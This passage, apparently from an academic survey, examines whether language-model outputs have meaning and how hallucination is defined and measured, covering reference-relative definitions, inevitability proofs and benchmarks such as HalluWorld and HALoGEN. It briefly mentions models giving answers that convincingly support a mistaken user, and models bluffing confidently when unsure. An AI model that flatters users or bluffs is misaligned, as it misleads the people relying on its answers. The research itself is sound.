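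Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for premise 1 with ambiguity. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, so her intention determines what "bat" meant, even though the other reading is more natural.

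Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to settle which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. They hold that the speaker's intentions settle this, and that these needn't be conscious. It is enough that a thought built from the concept of a bat causes Sita to use the word.

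On premise 2, they argue that models lack even these modest intentions. Software splits text into tokens by frequency, not meaning. The same kind of network can learn from brain scans or protein data, and nothing about its numbers shows that they represent language. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, whereas a model calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

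Current models repeatedly replace each word's vector (list of numbers) with one computed from the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors in texts about rivers and texts about money, as Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. This weakens one part of the case above, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment, which is true only of the vector that enters the network.

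There is also evidence that models can represent more than word patterns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation affected its behavior. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit belief requires internal units that correspond to the parts of some system and vary with their properties. The Othello model seems to come close to meeting this requirement for a board, though a board is much simpler than New York. The experiment doesn't show an implicit intention to communicate, which would take more than implicit belief.

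Stone and Stojnić (2026) offer a counterexample to Premise 1 in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They imagine a Dr. X who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse performs a test on a patient at 4pm, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The message was meaningful even though Dr. X never intended to tell the nurse anything. But Dr. X did intend to write English words with their usual meanings. The example therefore shows that meaning can differ from what a speaker had in mind, but not that it requires no intentions at all.

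### Meaning supplied by readers

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from chatbots. They propose that readers do this by pretending a competent speaker produced the text and interpreting it accordingly. They call the result "ersatz" meaning. Someone who finds an ant's trail shaped like an English sentence can interpret it in the same way.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé take a milder view in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They agree that a model has no direct access to the world, because only people have the experience relation that connects them to the world. They conclude that models "circumvent" the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by drawing on text whose words people have already connected to things. They treat the reader's interpretation of an output as an ordinary part of the process instead of a pretense, so outputs can be true or false in the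 usual way.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) raise a problem for theories that locate meaning in readers. A sentence blown into the sand by the wind is just as readable as one written by a person, so a theory based only on readers can't explain why only the person's sentence has a meaning. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but it matters little to an evaluator, because a passerby who found "Paris is the capital of Spain" blown into the sand could still work out that the sentence, read as English, is false.

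### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* for a stronger connection between models' words and the world. They compare ants that happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with Luke, a logic student who texts the same sentence. Luke is wrong about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but the ants aren't wrong about anyone.

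Suppose Luke got the name from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead, yet his word "Peano" still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this through semantic externalism, the view, associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head. A chain of earlier uses connects Luke's word to Peano. The same chains connect the words in a model's training text to what they refer to, so a model trained on the article might refer to Peano too, in which case its output would be meaningful but false.

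Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community whose history determines what a word refers to, but they argue that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. In their thought experiment, Izzy grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language only from a text screen. Most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. However, Izzy has a mind, so his case doesn't show whether reference requires intentions.

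Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that history alone can't fix reference. Every sample in the history of the word "water" contained H₂O, but it also contained oxygen, so the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O instead of oxygen. Kripke's own account also requires people who pick up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Without this requirement, someone who names a pet aardvark Napoleon would still refer to the emperor.

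The oxygen problem also arises for human speakers, because their words have the same history. It shows that reference requires something beyond that history. Ostertag grants that nothing in principle prevents models' outputs from referring if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to earlier users.

Lederman and Mahowald propose a way that a model's words could have meaning even if the model has no intentions. If a page about Shakespeare falls into a malfunctioning photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, because they inherit their meaning from the original. New sentences can inherit meaning too. A simple program that replaces the names in existing sentences might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful even if no one has ever written it. Its words and structure both come from human text. Lederman and Mahowald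 argue that language models do the same on a larger scale, because they reliably produce intelligible text from intelligible text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If nothing else about the text differed, a model trained on it would learn the same parameters and give the same outputs as one trained on English. But a photocopier in that community would also print the same pages as one in ours, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies keep the meaning of their originals. An externalist would expect the same output to mean different things in the two communities. Their better point is that a model, unlike a photocopier, changes the text. It is unclear how much rearrangement meaning can survive, since Lederman and Mahowald admit that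 "intelligible" may have vague boundaries.

Grindrod thinks much of this debate applies the wrong kind of theory. He asks whether a model uses words from a language that already exists, rather than whether its internal states have content, as a mind's do. He adapts Gareth Evans's distinction between producers of a naming practice, who can deal directly with the thing named, and consumers, who rely on information that others have passed on. A language model is only a consumer of every name it uses, just as everyone alive today is only a consumer of the name "Aristotle".

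Grindrod also applies Ruth Millikan's theory, on which words survive because they are useful to speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, often produce true beliefs. A particular use of a word gets its meaning from this history of reproduction, not from a thought that accompanies it. A model's output is arguably part of that history, unlike an ant's trail.

Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a naming practice, mainly to deal with names and words that have several meanings. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests, following Michaelson, that what happens later in a conversation can determine what a word refers to. A chatbot's "bat" could then refer to the animal because the next few sentences are about wings.

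### Meaning as inferential role

Inferentialists explain a sentence's meaning through its connections to other sentences. On Robert Brandom's version, the meaning lies in what the sentence follows from, what follows from it, and the norms people apply to such inferences. Anyone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France is committed to France having a capital and can't consistently add that its only capital is Lyon. Arai and Tsugawa think inferentialism suits language models because it doesn't require psychological intentions or internal pictures of the world. They reject truth-conditional semantics for models partly because it would make the outputs meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. This reason won't persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who accept that the outputs are meaningless.

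Something besides a word's inferential role must help determine when sentences containing it are true. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical makeup. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences with the word "water". Yet "this is water", said of a glass of H₂O, would be true in Earth's English and false in Twin Earth's.

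Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for models, based partly on training with human ratings. On this theory, a model's output is true relative to a consensus, which isn't the same as being true of the actual world. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which non-expert raters often preferred answers that convincingly supported a mistaken user. A false answer could therefore be true relative to a consensus among such raters.

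### Mácha: hallucination without propositions

In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Mácha argues that models hallucinate because they have no internal representation of propositions. He uses "hallucination" for false or fabricated factual claims. He reasons that a model must represent truth to avoid making such claims, and that representing truth requires representing propositions, the things that are true or false. Current models represent tokens, with each fact spread over many parameters.

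He separates this from the "truth source problem", which is that training data and prompts contain falsehoods. A model trained only on truths could still combine them into something false. For the same reason, he thinks symbol grounding wouldn't cure hallucination. Even if every word in a model's vocabulary had the right connection to the world, "Lyon is the capital of France" would still be false.

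Mácha's best evidence comes from attempts to edit models. When De Cao and colleagues corrected a model's answer about the capital of Namibia to Windhoek, the model became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. If it stored the two facts as separate propositions, changing one shouldn't affect the other. Mácha suggests building models in which basic propositions have independent directions in the vector space, though he presents this as a research program, not a working design.

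The Namibia example shows that models don't store facts separately, but it doesn't follow that they don't represent propositions. Mácha's definition requires a proposition to be a discrete unit that one can find and change independently, and it's doubtful that human memory works this way. He also acknowledges that basic propositions "are indeed represented" in current models, in distributed form, and that researchers have found directions in models' internal activity associated with truth. Models may therefore represent propositions unreliably rather than not at all.

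The philosopher David Chalmers, Mácha's main opponent, also argues that training often rewards true answers and that predicting text well may itself require mostly true beliefs. Mácha answers that statistically likely text isn't always true, which is right, but Chalmers claims only that training rewards truth imperfectly. Mácha also argues that models' "massive falsity" prevents anyone from interpreting them as having beliefs. He would need a measured error rate to support this, but his argument is mostly conceptual. Stone and Stojnić give a small example on the other side, in which the journalist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find camps for his children and it listed almost a dozen, all real.

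In any case, something can express a proposition without representing one. A printed timetable represents nothing to itself, but it can be wrong about when a train leaves. Mácha's explanation works only if outputs express propositions, since otherwise they couldn't be the false claims he sets out to explain.

### A citation with no paper behind it

Fabricated references are among the best-known hallucinations, and Stone and Stojnić note that such references have damaged court cases and government reports. Suppose a model outputs "Smith (2019) showed that coffee improves memory", but no such work exists. Whether this sentence is false depends on how names and descriptions that refer to nothing should be treated, which is an old disagreement.

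Bertrand Russell's answer, from 1905, was that it is false. He analyzed "the present king of France is bald" as the claim that exactly one person is now king of France and that this person is bald. He treated ordinary names as abbreviated descriptions. Let $S(x)$ mean that $x$ is the 2019 work by Smith that the citation describes, and let $D(x)$ mean that $x$ showed that coffee improves memory. The output then amounts to

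$$\exists x\,\big(S(x) \land \forall y\,(S(y) \rightarrow y = x) \land D(x)\big).$$

Nothing satisfies $S$, so the claim is false.

Gottlob Frege argued in 1892 that a sentence containing a name that refers to nothing can make sense but is neither true nor false. P. F. Strawson reached a similar conclusion about descriptions in 1950. He held that someone who calls the king of France bald *presupposes* that there is a king, and if there isn't, the question of whether the statement is true doesn't arise.

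Let $T$ be the set of worlds where Smith's work exists and showed the effect, and $F$ the set where it exists and didn't. The actual world is in neither set, so everyone agrees that the output isn't true. For Russell, a claim that isn't true is false, so the output is false in every world outside $T$, whereas for Frege and Strawson it is false only in the worlds in $F$.

On their view, then, an output can be hallucinated without being false. The citation fails any test of support, because no source contains Smith's finding, but it doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of hallucination, which requires a false statement. Some later theories hold that a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence, so a sentence with an empty name expresses no complete proposition. On these theories, the citation would pass Floridi, Jia and Tohmé's check, as a refusal does.

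Evaluators can avoid this result by checking what an output presupposes as well as what it asserts. "There is a 2019 work by Smith showing that coffee improves memory" is false on all these views if no such work exists. Evaluators should check the finding separately, because coffee might improve memory whether or not Smith studied it.

Whether a made-up citation contains an empty name also depends on its details. If a model credits a nonexistent paper to Smith, a real psychologist, the sentence "Smith showed in 2019 that coffee improves memory" contains no empty name, and it is false if Smith showed no such thing.

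A citation that happens to match a real paper is a harder case. Suppose a model attributes a finding to "Smith (2019)", and an obscure Smith really did publish it that year, but no trace of the paper reached the model. On Russell's analysis, the output is true by accident, because exactly one work fits the description. If reference requires a chain of earlier uses, the output doesn't refer to that paper, because no such chain connects them.

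Lederman and Mahowald discuss a case that favors the descriptive answer. They asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a historical figure and give true facts about the person. It described a "Marion Starlight" who had a role in the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although the training text probably never used it that way. But their prompt asked for a real person under an invented name, and no one asked the model to invent Smith.

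### Judging outputs without settling the debate

If words get their reference from their history, many model outputs are true or false in the same way as human sentences. If readers supply the content, an output is true or false on a given reading, regardless of what the model understands. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". On their view, an evaluator can judge the proposition a reader assigns to an output, but not the output itself.

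Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view matters more for explaining how people learn from models. If outputs assert nothing, they aren't testimony, so someone who gets directions from a chatbot hasn't taken anyone's word for them. They leave open how such a person comes to know the way.

Evaluators also have to interpret outputs somewhat differently from other readers. Asked whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot might answer that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that readers take "bat" to mean the animal rather than the sports equipment partly because the other reading would be obviously false. That is sensible for someone who wants to learn about mammals, but an evaluator who always chose the true reading would miss real errors. The evaluator therefore has to decide what an output means before checking whether it is true.

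## Hallucination defined against a chosen reference

After deciding what an output means, an evaluator checks its claims against a reference. Liu and colleagues include the choice of reference in their definition of hallucination, which they published in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. They argue that most earlier definitions rely on a source of truth without specifying it.

### The parts of the definition

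Liu and colleagues start with a reference world model, $W = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{H}, \mathcal{R})$. $\mathcal{S}$ is a set of possible states of the world, $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of rules about which states and histories can go together. In chess, a state is a position, a history is the sequence of moves that led to it, and the rules are those of the game.

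Four more parts connect $W$ to an output $y$ that a model gives in response to an input $x$:

- The view function $V$ selects part of $W$, so $V(W,x) \subseteq \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{H}$.
- The conflict policy $P$ settles which source wins when sources disagree, for example "the document overrides the model's memory".
- $C(y)$ is the set of claims in $y$ that a user can observe.
- The truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ gives each claim $c$ one of three values: true, false or unknown.

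The output hallucinates relative to $W$ and $P$ if and only if

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

An output fails if it contains even one false claim, so a biography with 99 true claims and one false one fails just as a pure fabrication does. An output that answers "Unknown" or makes no claims does not fail.

### The same words under different references

In the first of Liu and colleagues' four examples, a news article reports that TechCorp had quarterly revenue of \$2.1 billion, below the \$2.3 billion analysts expected, and that its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply chain disruptions. A model's summary gives the right revenue but states that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that Smith praised its strong performance. The article is the reference and nothing may override it, so the last two claims are false and the summary hallucinates.

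Suppose the journalist got the forecast wrong and analysts had really expected \$2.0 billion. "TechCorp exceeded analyst expectations" is still a hallucination if $W$ is the article, but it is true if $W$ is the analysts' own forecasts. If $W$ contains both, whether the sentence is a hallucination depends on which source ranks higher under $P$.

The verdict on the claim about Smith depends on the rules. The article doesn't rule out praise from Smith, since an executive can blame suppliers and praise the company in the same call. "Unknown" would therefore be a reasonable verdict, but Liu and colleagues' rules treat the article as a complete description of events, so anything it leaves out counts as not having happened.

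Liu and colleagues want their definition to reproduce the older ones, including the summarization researchers' rule against unsupported additions. It does so when the article is treated as complete, but if the article is treated as merely authoritative, extrinsic additions are labeled "unknown" and no longer count as hallucinations.

In the second example, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers that Haruki Murakami won for novels exploring alienation and surrealism. The reference is the real world, as recorded by the Nobel authorities. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize, so the answer is a hallucination. The model has no documents to consult, so $V$ is empty, but the answer is still false because the truth function uses $W$. If the question had been about a novel in which Murakami wins, the same answer would have been true relative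 to that novel.

In the third example, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The software retrieves an encyclopedia entry that describes Freedonia as a fictional country from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. The policy ranks the retrieved entry first, so the two claims about Freedstadt are false and the population is unknown. If the user is writing a story and the policy instead ranks the prompt first, nothing in the answer is false, because the prompt names no capital and gives no population.

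In the last example, an agent (a model that takes actions) has to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose buttons are labeled "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn", which implies that such a button exists. Liu and colleagues use the page's code as the reference and don't let instructions override it, so the agent has hallucinated. Under a policy that ranked the instruction above the code, the claim "There is a Submit button available" would not be a hallucination. The definition allows such a policy, though it would be a foolish one for a web browser.

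Whether this claim is true also depends on its wording. In HTML, a button inside a form submits the form unless the code specifies otherwise, so both of these are technically submit buttons. The claim is therefore true if it describes what the buttons do, but false if it describes their labels.

Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for mistaken beliefs about the world, and to separate it from cases where a model is unsure but training has rewarded it for sounding confident. Their formula can't separate the two because it evaluates only the claims. If a bluff and an honest mistake use the same words, the formula classifies them the same way.

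### Two ways for a falsehood to pass

Suppose an output $y$ passes the test but contains a claim $c$ that is false in the actual world $w^*$. If the evaluator included $c$ in $C(y)$, then $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ can't be "false", because the output passed. It must be either "true", in which case the reference is wrong about $c$, or "unknown", in which case the reference doesn't determine whether $c$ is true.

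The TechCorp article can illustrate both. Suppose the article is authoritative but not complete, analysts really expected \$2.0 billion, and the company has 9,000 employees, a number the article doesn't mention.

| Claim | According to the article | In the actual world | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was \$2.1 billion | True | True | Passes |
| TechCorp missed expectations | True | False | Passes |
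| TechCorp exceeded expectations | False | True | Hallucination |
| Revenue was \$3 billion | False | False | Hallucination |
| TechCorp has 9,000 employees | Unknown | True | Passes |
| TechCorp has 90,000 employees | Unknown | False | Passes |

When a reference is wrong, it is often because it is out of date. A copy of Wikipedia saved in 2023 may name a prime minister who has since left office. The entry was correct when it was saved, but a check against it now would mark a false claim about who holds the office as true.

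Gaps in the reference are a bigger problem for obscure topics. An invented detail about a famous physicist will probably contradict something in an encyclopedia, but one about a village schoolteacher won't. Checking for contradictions therefore works least well on topics where a model is likely to have the least information.

Passing guarantees truth if the reference is correct and decides every claim, because any output with a false claim then fails. In fact, the reference only has to return "false" for every false claim. If it also rejects some true claims, some true outputs will count as hallucinations. Treating an article as complete has this effect. False claims no longer pass just because the article doesn't mention them, but true additions are rejected too, and claims that repeat the article's own mistakes still pass.

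Liu and colleagues acknowledge that open questions have no complete reference. In practice, $W$ is a limited source from a particular date, such as a Wikipedia snapshot or a set of clinical guidelines. They write that this moves the goal "from judging absolute truth to judging referential consistency", and they accept that $P$ may be subjective when sources disagree. This position is sensible, but it is hard to square with their description of $W$ as capturing "what is objectively true in a given context", which is accurate only if someone has chosen $W$ well.

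### A reference that is correct by definition

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) avoid both problems by assuming a ground-truth function $f$ that gives every input $s$ exactly one correct output, $f(s)$. Let $h^{[i]}$ be the model $h$ after training on $i$ examples. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage $i$, there is some input $s$ for which $h^{[i]}(s) \neq f(s)$.

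A model is then free of hallucination only if, at some stage of training, it gives the correct output for every possible input. Freedom from hallucination guarantees correctness here because the definition equates the two. But the definition also counts a correct answer as a failure if its wording differs from $f(s)$, and it counts "I don't know" as a failure unless $f(s)$ is "I don't know". Xu and colleagues depart from this definition when they later write that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. That claim follows from Liu and colleagues' definition but not from Xu and colleagues' own.

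Their main theorem is that for every computable model there is a computable $f$ with respect to which the model hallucinates, however long it trains. The proof uses diagonalization, Georg Cantor's method for comparing infinite sets. They list all the model's training stages as $\hat h_0, \hat h_1, \hat h_2, \dots$ and all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. They then choose $f$ so that $f(s_0)$ differs from $\hat h_0$'s output for $s_0$, $f(s_1)$ differs from $\hat h_1$'s output for $s_1$, and so on. Every stage is therefore wrong about at least one input.

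A small change makes every stage wrong on infinitely many inputs. We choose $f(s_i)$ to differ from the outputs of all the stages $\hat h_0, \dots, \hat h_i$ on $s_i$. Stage $\hat h_5$, for example, is then wrong about $s_5$ and every input after it. The same construction works for many models at once, as long as a program can list them.

The theorem shows that the model hallucinates relative to some $f$, but not that this $f$ matches the facts. The construction of $f$ does not depend on what the inputs mean. If $s_0$ is "What is 2 + 2?" and $\hat h_0$ answers "4", then $f$ must give some other answer, and "4" becomes a hallucination. A true output can therefore be a hallucination in this formal world.

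Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because the formal world is part of it. Their better evidence comes from tasks of known difficulty. Listing every string of $n$ letters that uses only "a" and "b" takes at least $2^n$ steps, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially must fail once $n$ is large enough. They tested five models released by early 2024, and all of them failed by $n = 7$. But the theorem doesn't explain these failures, because the list for $n = 7$ has only 128 strings, or 896 characters, and takes very little computation to produce.

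### Rare inputs and open worlds

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) replace the single correct output with a set of acceptable outputs, $F_0(s)$, for each input $s$. A model hallucinates on $s$ if its output isn't in this set. The set can include paraphrases and honest replies to unanswerable questions. For example, if asked whether the continuum hypothesis (a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets) is true, a model could acceptably answer that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it.

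Diagonalization still works, so there is an $F_0$ for which every model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. But users may rarely type any of those inputs. Suppose users type input 1 half the time, input 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. Infinitely many inputs follow the tenth, but users type one of them less than once in a thousand times.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough training data can push the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, if all the answers in the data are acceptable. Their proof uses a "rote memorizer", which stores the answers it has seen and outputs nothing for any other input. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the inputs, so the method isn't practical, and they don't claim it is. But their result does show that diagonalization can't explain everyday hallucinations. Like "true in $W$", "acceptable"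 is relative to a chosen reference. If $F_0$ includes a popular misconception, a model that repeats it doesn't count as hallucinating.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025), who wasn't part of the 2024 team, agrees with the conclusion of Xu and colleagues but makes three objections to their argument. The first is that not every error is a hallucination. In one example, a tester asks for 1 + 1, rejects "2" and insists on 3. Once the model learns to answer "3", the tester insists on 4, so the model is always wrong, but only because the standard keeps changing.

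The second objection is that real inputs have limited length, so there are finitely many and a training set could in theory contain them all. This is correct but of little use, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ inputs of 100 tokens. The third objection is that "I don't know" is not a wrong answer, even though it differs from the correct one.

Xu instead bases the inevitability of hallucination on the open world assumption, which holds that an intelligent system faces unlimited time, space and tasks, so its past experience may not apply to what comes next. Bertrand Russell's turkey is an example, since it expects to be fed every morning until the day someone slaughters it. Xu separates false memorization, where a model contradicts its own training data, from false generalization, where it makes an error on something new. More training can correct false memorization,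 but false generalization remains possible after any finite amount of experience.

Xu doesn't count errors as hallucinations if they arise because the world has changed. A model that still names Chang'an, a former capital of China, as the current one has outdated knowledge but isn't hallucinating. This is another reason a false output may not count as a hallucination, and it depends on what caused the error instead of on any reference.

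The argument from the open world shows that nothing guarantees a correct answer, not that errors must happen. Xu's own third objection also allows that a model could avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything outside its training data. Xu responds that nobody wants such a machine, and that a system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1\*2. This is reasonable, but it makes hallucination a consequence of being useful rather than inevitable for every model.

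Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works out part of that tradeoff for yes-or-no questions in mathematics. A hallucination here is a wrong "yes" or "no", and abstaining never counts as one. Imamura uses a classical result in logic to show that, for any consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, no program can always give a response while answering "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes. This holds even if the program may abstain on all other statements.

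The reason is that Kurt Gödel's methods let us write a statement $\varphi$ that amounts to "the program does not answer 'yes' to $\varphi$". If the program answers "yes", the theory can verify this by following the computation, so it refutes $\varphi$, and the correct answer was "no". If the program answers "no" or abstains, the theory can verify that too, so it proves $\varphi$, and the correct answer was "yes". A program that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory settles. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often a real system would have to abstain.

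### Worlds where a program can compute the truth

Liu and colleagues recommend testing models in artificial worlds, where the evaluator knows all the facts. Several of the same researchers released such a benchmark, *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), with three kinds of world.

The first has 839 questions about 33 small grid worlds. A model reads a description of rooms containing balls, keys and doors, sometimes with fire or rising water, and answers questions such as how many blue balls are visible. The second has 350 questions about chess. Software takes positions from real puzzles and usually plays 14 random legal moves, so the model can't rely on having seen the position before. A typical question is whether White can legally capture a particular pawn. The third has 529 questions about recorded sessions in which GPT-4o-mini, an older model, attempted 110 software tasks on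 a Linux computer.

The questions test five abilities: reading off what is visible, remembering earlier observations, predicting the effects of actions, recognizing when the evidence is insufficient, and combining information from several places. The chess questions omit recognizing insufficient evidence because the position is always fully determined. The table gives overall hallucination rates for some of the models. "Thinking" means the model could reason at length before answering.

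| Model | Grid worlds | Chess | Linux sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3, thinking | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

The overall error rates average over large differences between types of question. In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was visible but 25.3% of those about causes and effects. Thinking made Claude Opus 4.6 slightly better at the first type and worse at the second, where its error rate rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. In the Linux sessions, GPT-5.5's error rate stayed below 3% in every category except recognizing insufficient evidence, where it was 23.1%. Comparing thinking models with other models isn't entirely fair, because the thinking models had far more room to work out their answers.

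Some of the worlds test the conflict policy directly. In the grid worlds, notice boards sometimes contain lies, and under the policy a model should trust what it observes over what it reads. In one version of the chess test, the model sees the correct chessboard along with a line of standard notation with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%. These answers are errors because the policy ranks the chessboard above the notation, and an answer that followed the notation faithfully would be correct if the policy were reversed.

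Liu and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that models consistently trust written testimony over observation. On one puzzle, adding an accurate notice board raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 28.4% to 42.0% but lowered o3's from 18.8% to 13.7%.

The benchmark also departs from the definition behind it. Suppose a sealed room contains a red ball, and a model that has never seen inside guesses "a red ball". The claim is true in $W$, so it isn't a hallucination under the definition. But the answer key lists "can't determine", so the benchmark counts the guess as a hallucination. For questions like this, the benchmark tests whether the model had enough evidence, which depends on $V$ as well as $W$.

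In the grid worlds and chess, a program can compute the right answer because the world is itself a program. The simulator's record of where the red ball is can't be wrong, because the ball has no location apart from that record. The reference is therefore correct about everything in the world, and it always contains the answer to a well-chosen question. The answer keys for the Linux sessions are less reliable. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and answer keys from recordings of the sessions, and also rated whether each question was answerable. If it misread a session, a correct answer would count as a hallucination.

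Even in chess, a program can check only some claims. It can determine whether White can take the queen, but in most positions it can only estimate which move is best. Outside a simulation, facts are separate from the records of them. The Nobel archives are an excellent guide to who won the prize because the people who award the prize also keep the archives. No comparable record exists for whether coffee improves memory, so an evaluator has to rely on studies that may be wrong or may not address the question.

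## False answers that match the training data

Even when a chatbot answers from memory, an evaluator can ask whether the answer agrees with the text the model learned from. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as an output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. It treats factuality separately, as correctness according to established outside records. In Liu and colleagues' framework, the training data and the input would be the reference, so a false answer isn't a hallucination if the model learned the falsehood from its training data.

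This changes what "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" mean. Intrinsic hallucination now covers everything inconsistent with the input, including the unsupported additions to summaries that the older scheme called extrinsic. Extrinsic hallucination now means inconsistency with the training data. The change has confused some later researchers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) swaps the two definitions, and *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) adopts the scheme but describes extrinsic hallucination as a matter of "open-world factuality", although Bang and colleagues wanted to stop equating the two.

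### Tokyo, Cape Town and an invented bookstore

Bang and colleagues illustrate their position with a question about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that they took place in Tokyo, from July 23 to August 8, 2021. The example is set in December 2024, when the right answer was Paris. Bang and colleagues class the Tokyo answer as a failure of factuality but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. An answer of Cape Town would be an extrinsic hallucination. In a third version, the prompt includes a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

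Another user asks about a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse, which doesn't exist. The model describes it as a well-known shop with a unique collection of novels. Bang and colleagues reason that a nonexistent shop can't be in the training data, so the description is an extrinsic hallucination.

The verdicts on Cape Town and Storyhouse rest on two facts about the world, that Cape Town has never hosted the Games and that the shop doesn't exist. Neither fact determines what is in the training data, which may well include alternate-history fiction about a Cape Town Olympics.

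The Tokyo verdict has a different problem, because what "latest" refers to changes over time. An article from 2022 that calls Tokyo the latest Summer Olympics makes a claim about 2022, and that claim is still true. In December 2024, the same words make a different claim, which no document from before September 2023 made. The answer therefore matches the data's wording better than its claims. Text from 2023 also contained plenty about the Games planned for Paris the next summer, so a model given the current date could have worked out the right answer from its old data.

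Bowen Xu does not count outdated answers as hallucinations, as with Chang'an, but *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists information that was once accurate and no longer is as a type of hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues define hallucination as confident incorrectness and give the cutoff date of the training data as one cause. By their definition, the Tokyo answer is a hallucination.

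### Outdated facts, copied errors and misconceptions

An outdated fact was true when someone wrote it down. A copied error was false from the start, or became false when the model took it out of context. A popular misconception is a falsehood that many documents repeat, possibly more than correct it. In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Bang and colleagues illustrated their rule with answers that are wrong because the world has changed. The conference version exempts any inaccurate answer consistent with the training data, which covers all three kinds.

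*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) searches training text for the origins of models' errors. It defines a hallucination as a claim that conflicts with established knowledge or with the input, and sorts these errors into three types. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the training data. In a Type B error, the data contained the false claim, or something that became false out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither. An error can be both A and B if, for example, the training data includes news articles that give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and conspiracy sites that give it as Kenya.

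All of these are hallucinations for Ravichander and colleagues, but the definition based on training data splits them.

| Correct fact in the data? | False claim in the data? | Type of error | Inconsistent with the data, so a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A | Yes |
| No | Yes | B | No |
| Yes | Yes | A and B | No |
| No | No | C | Yes |

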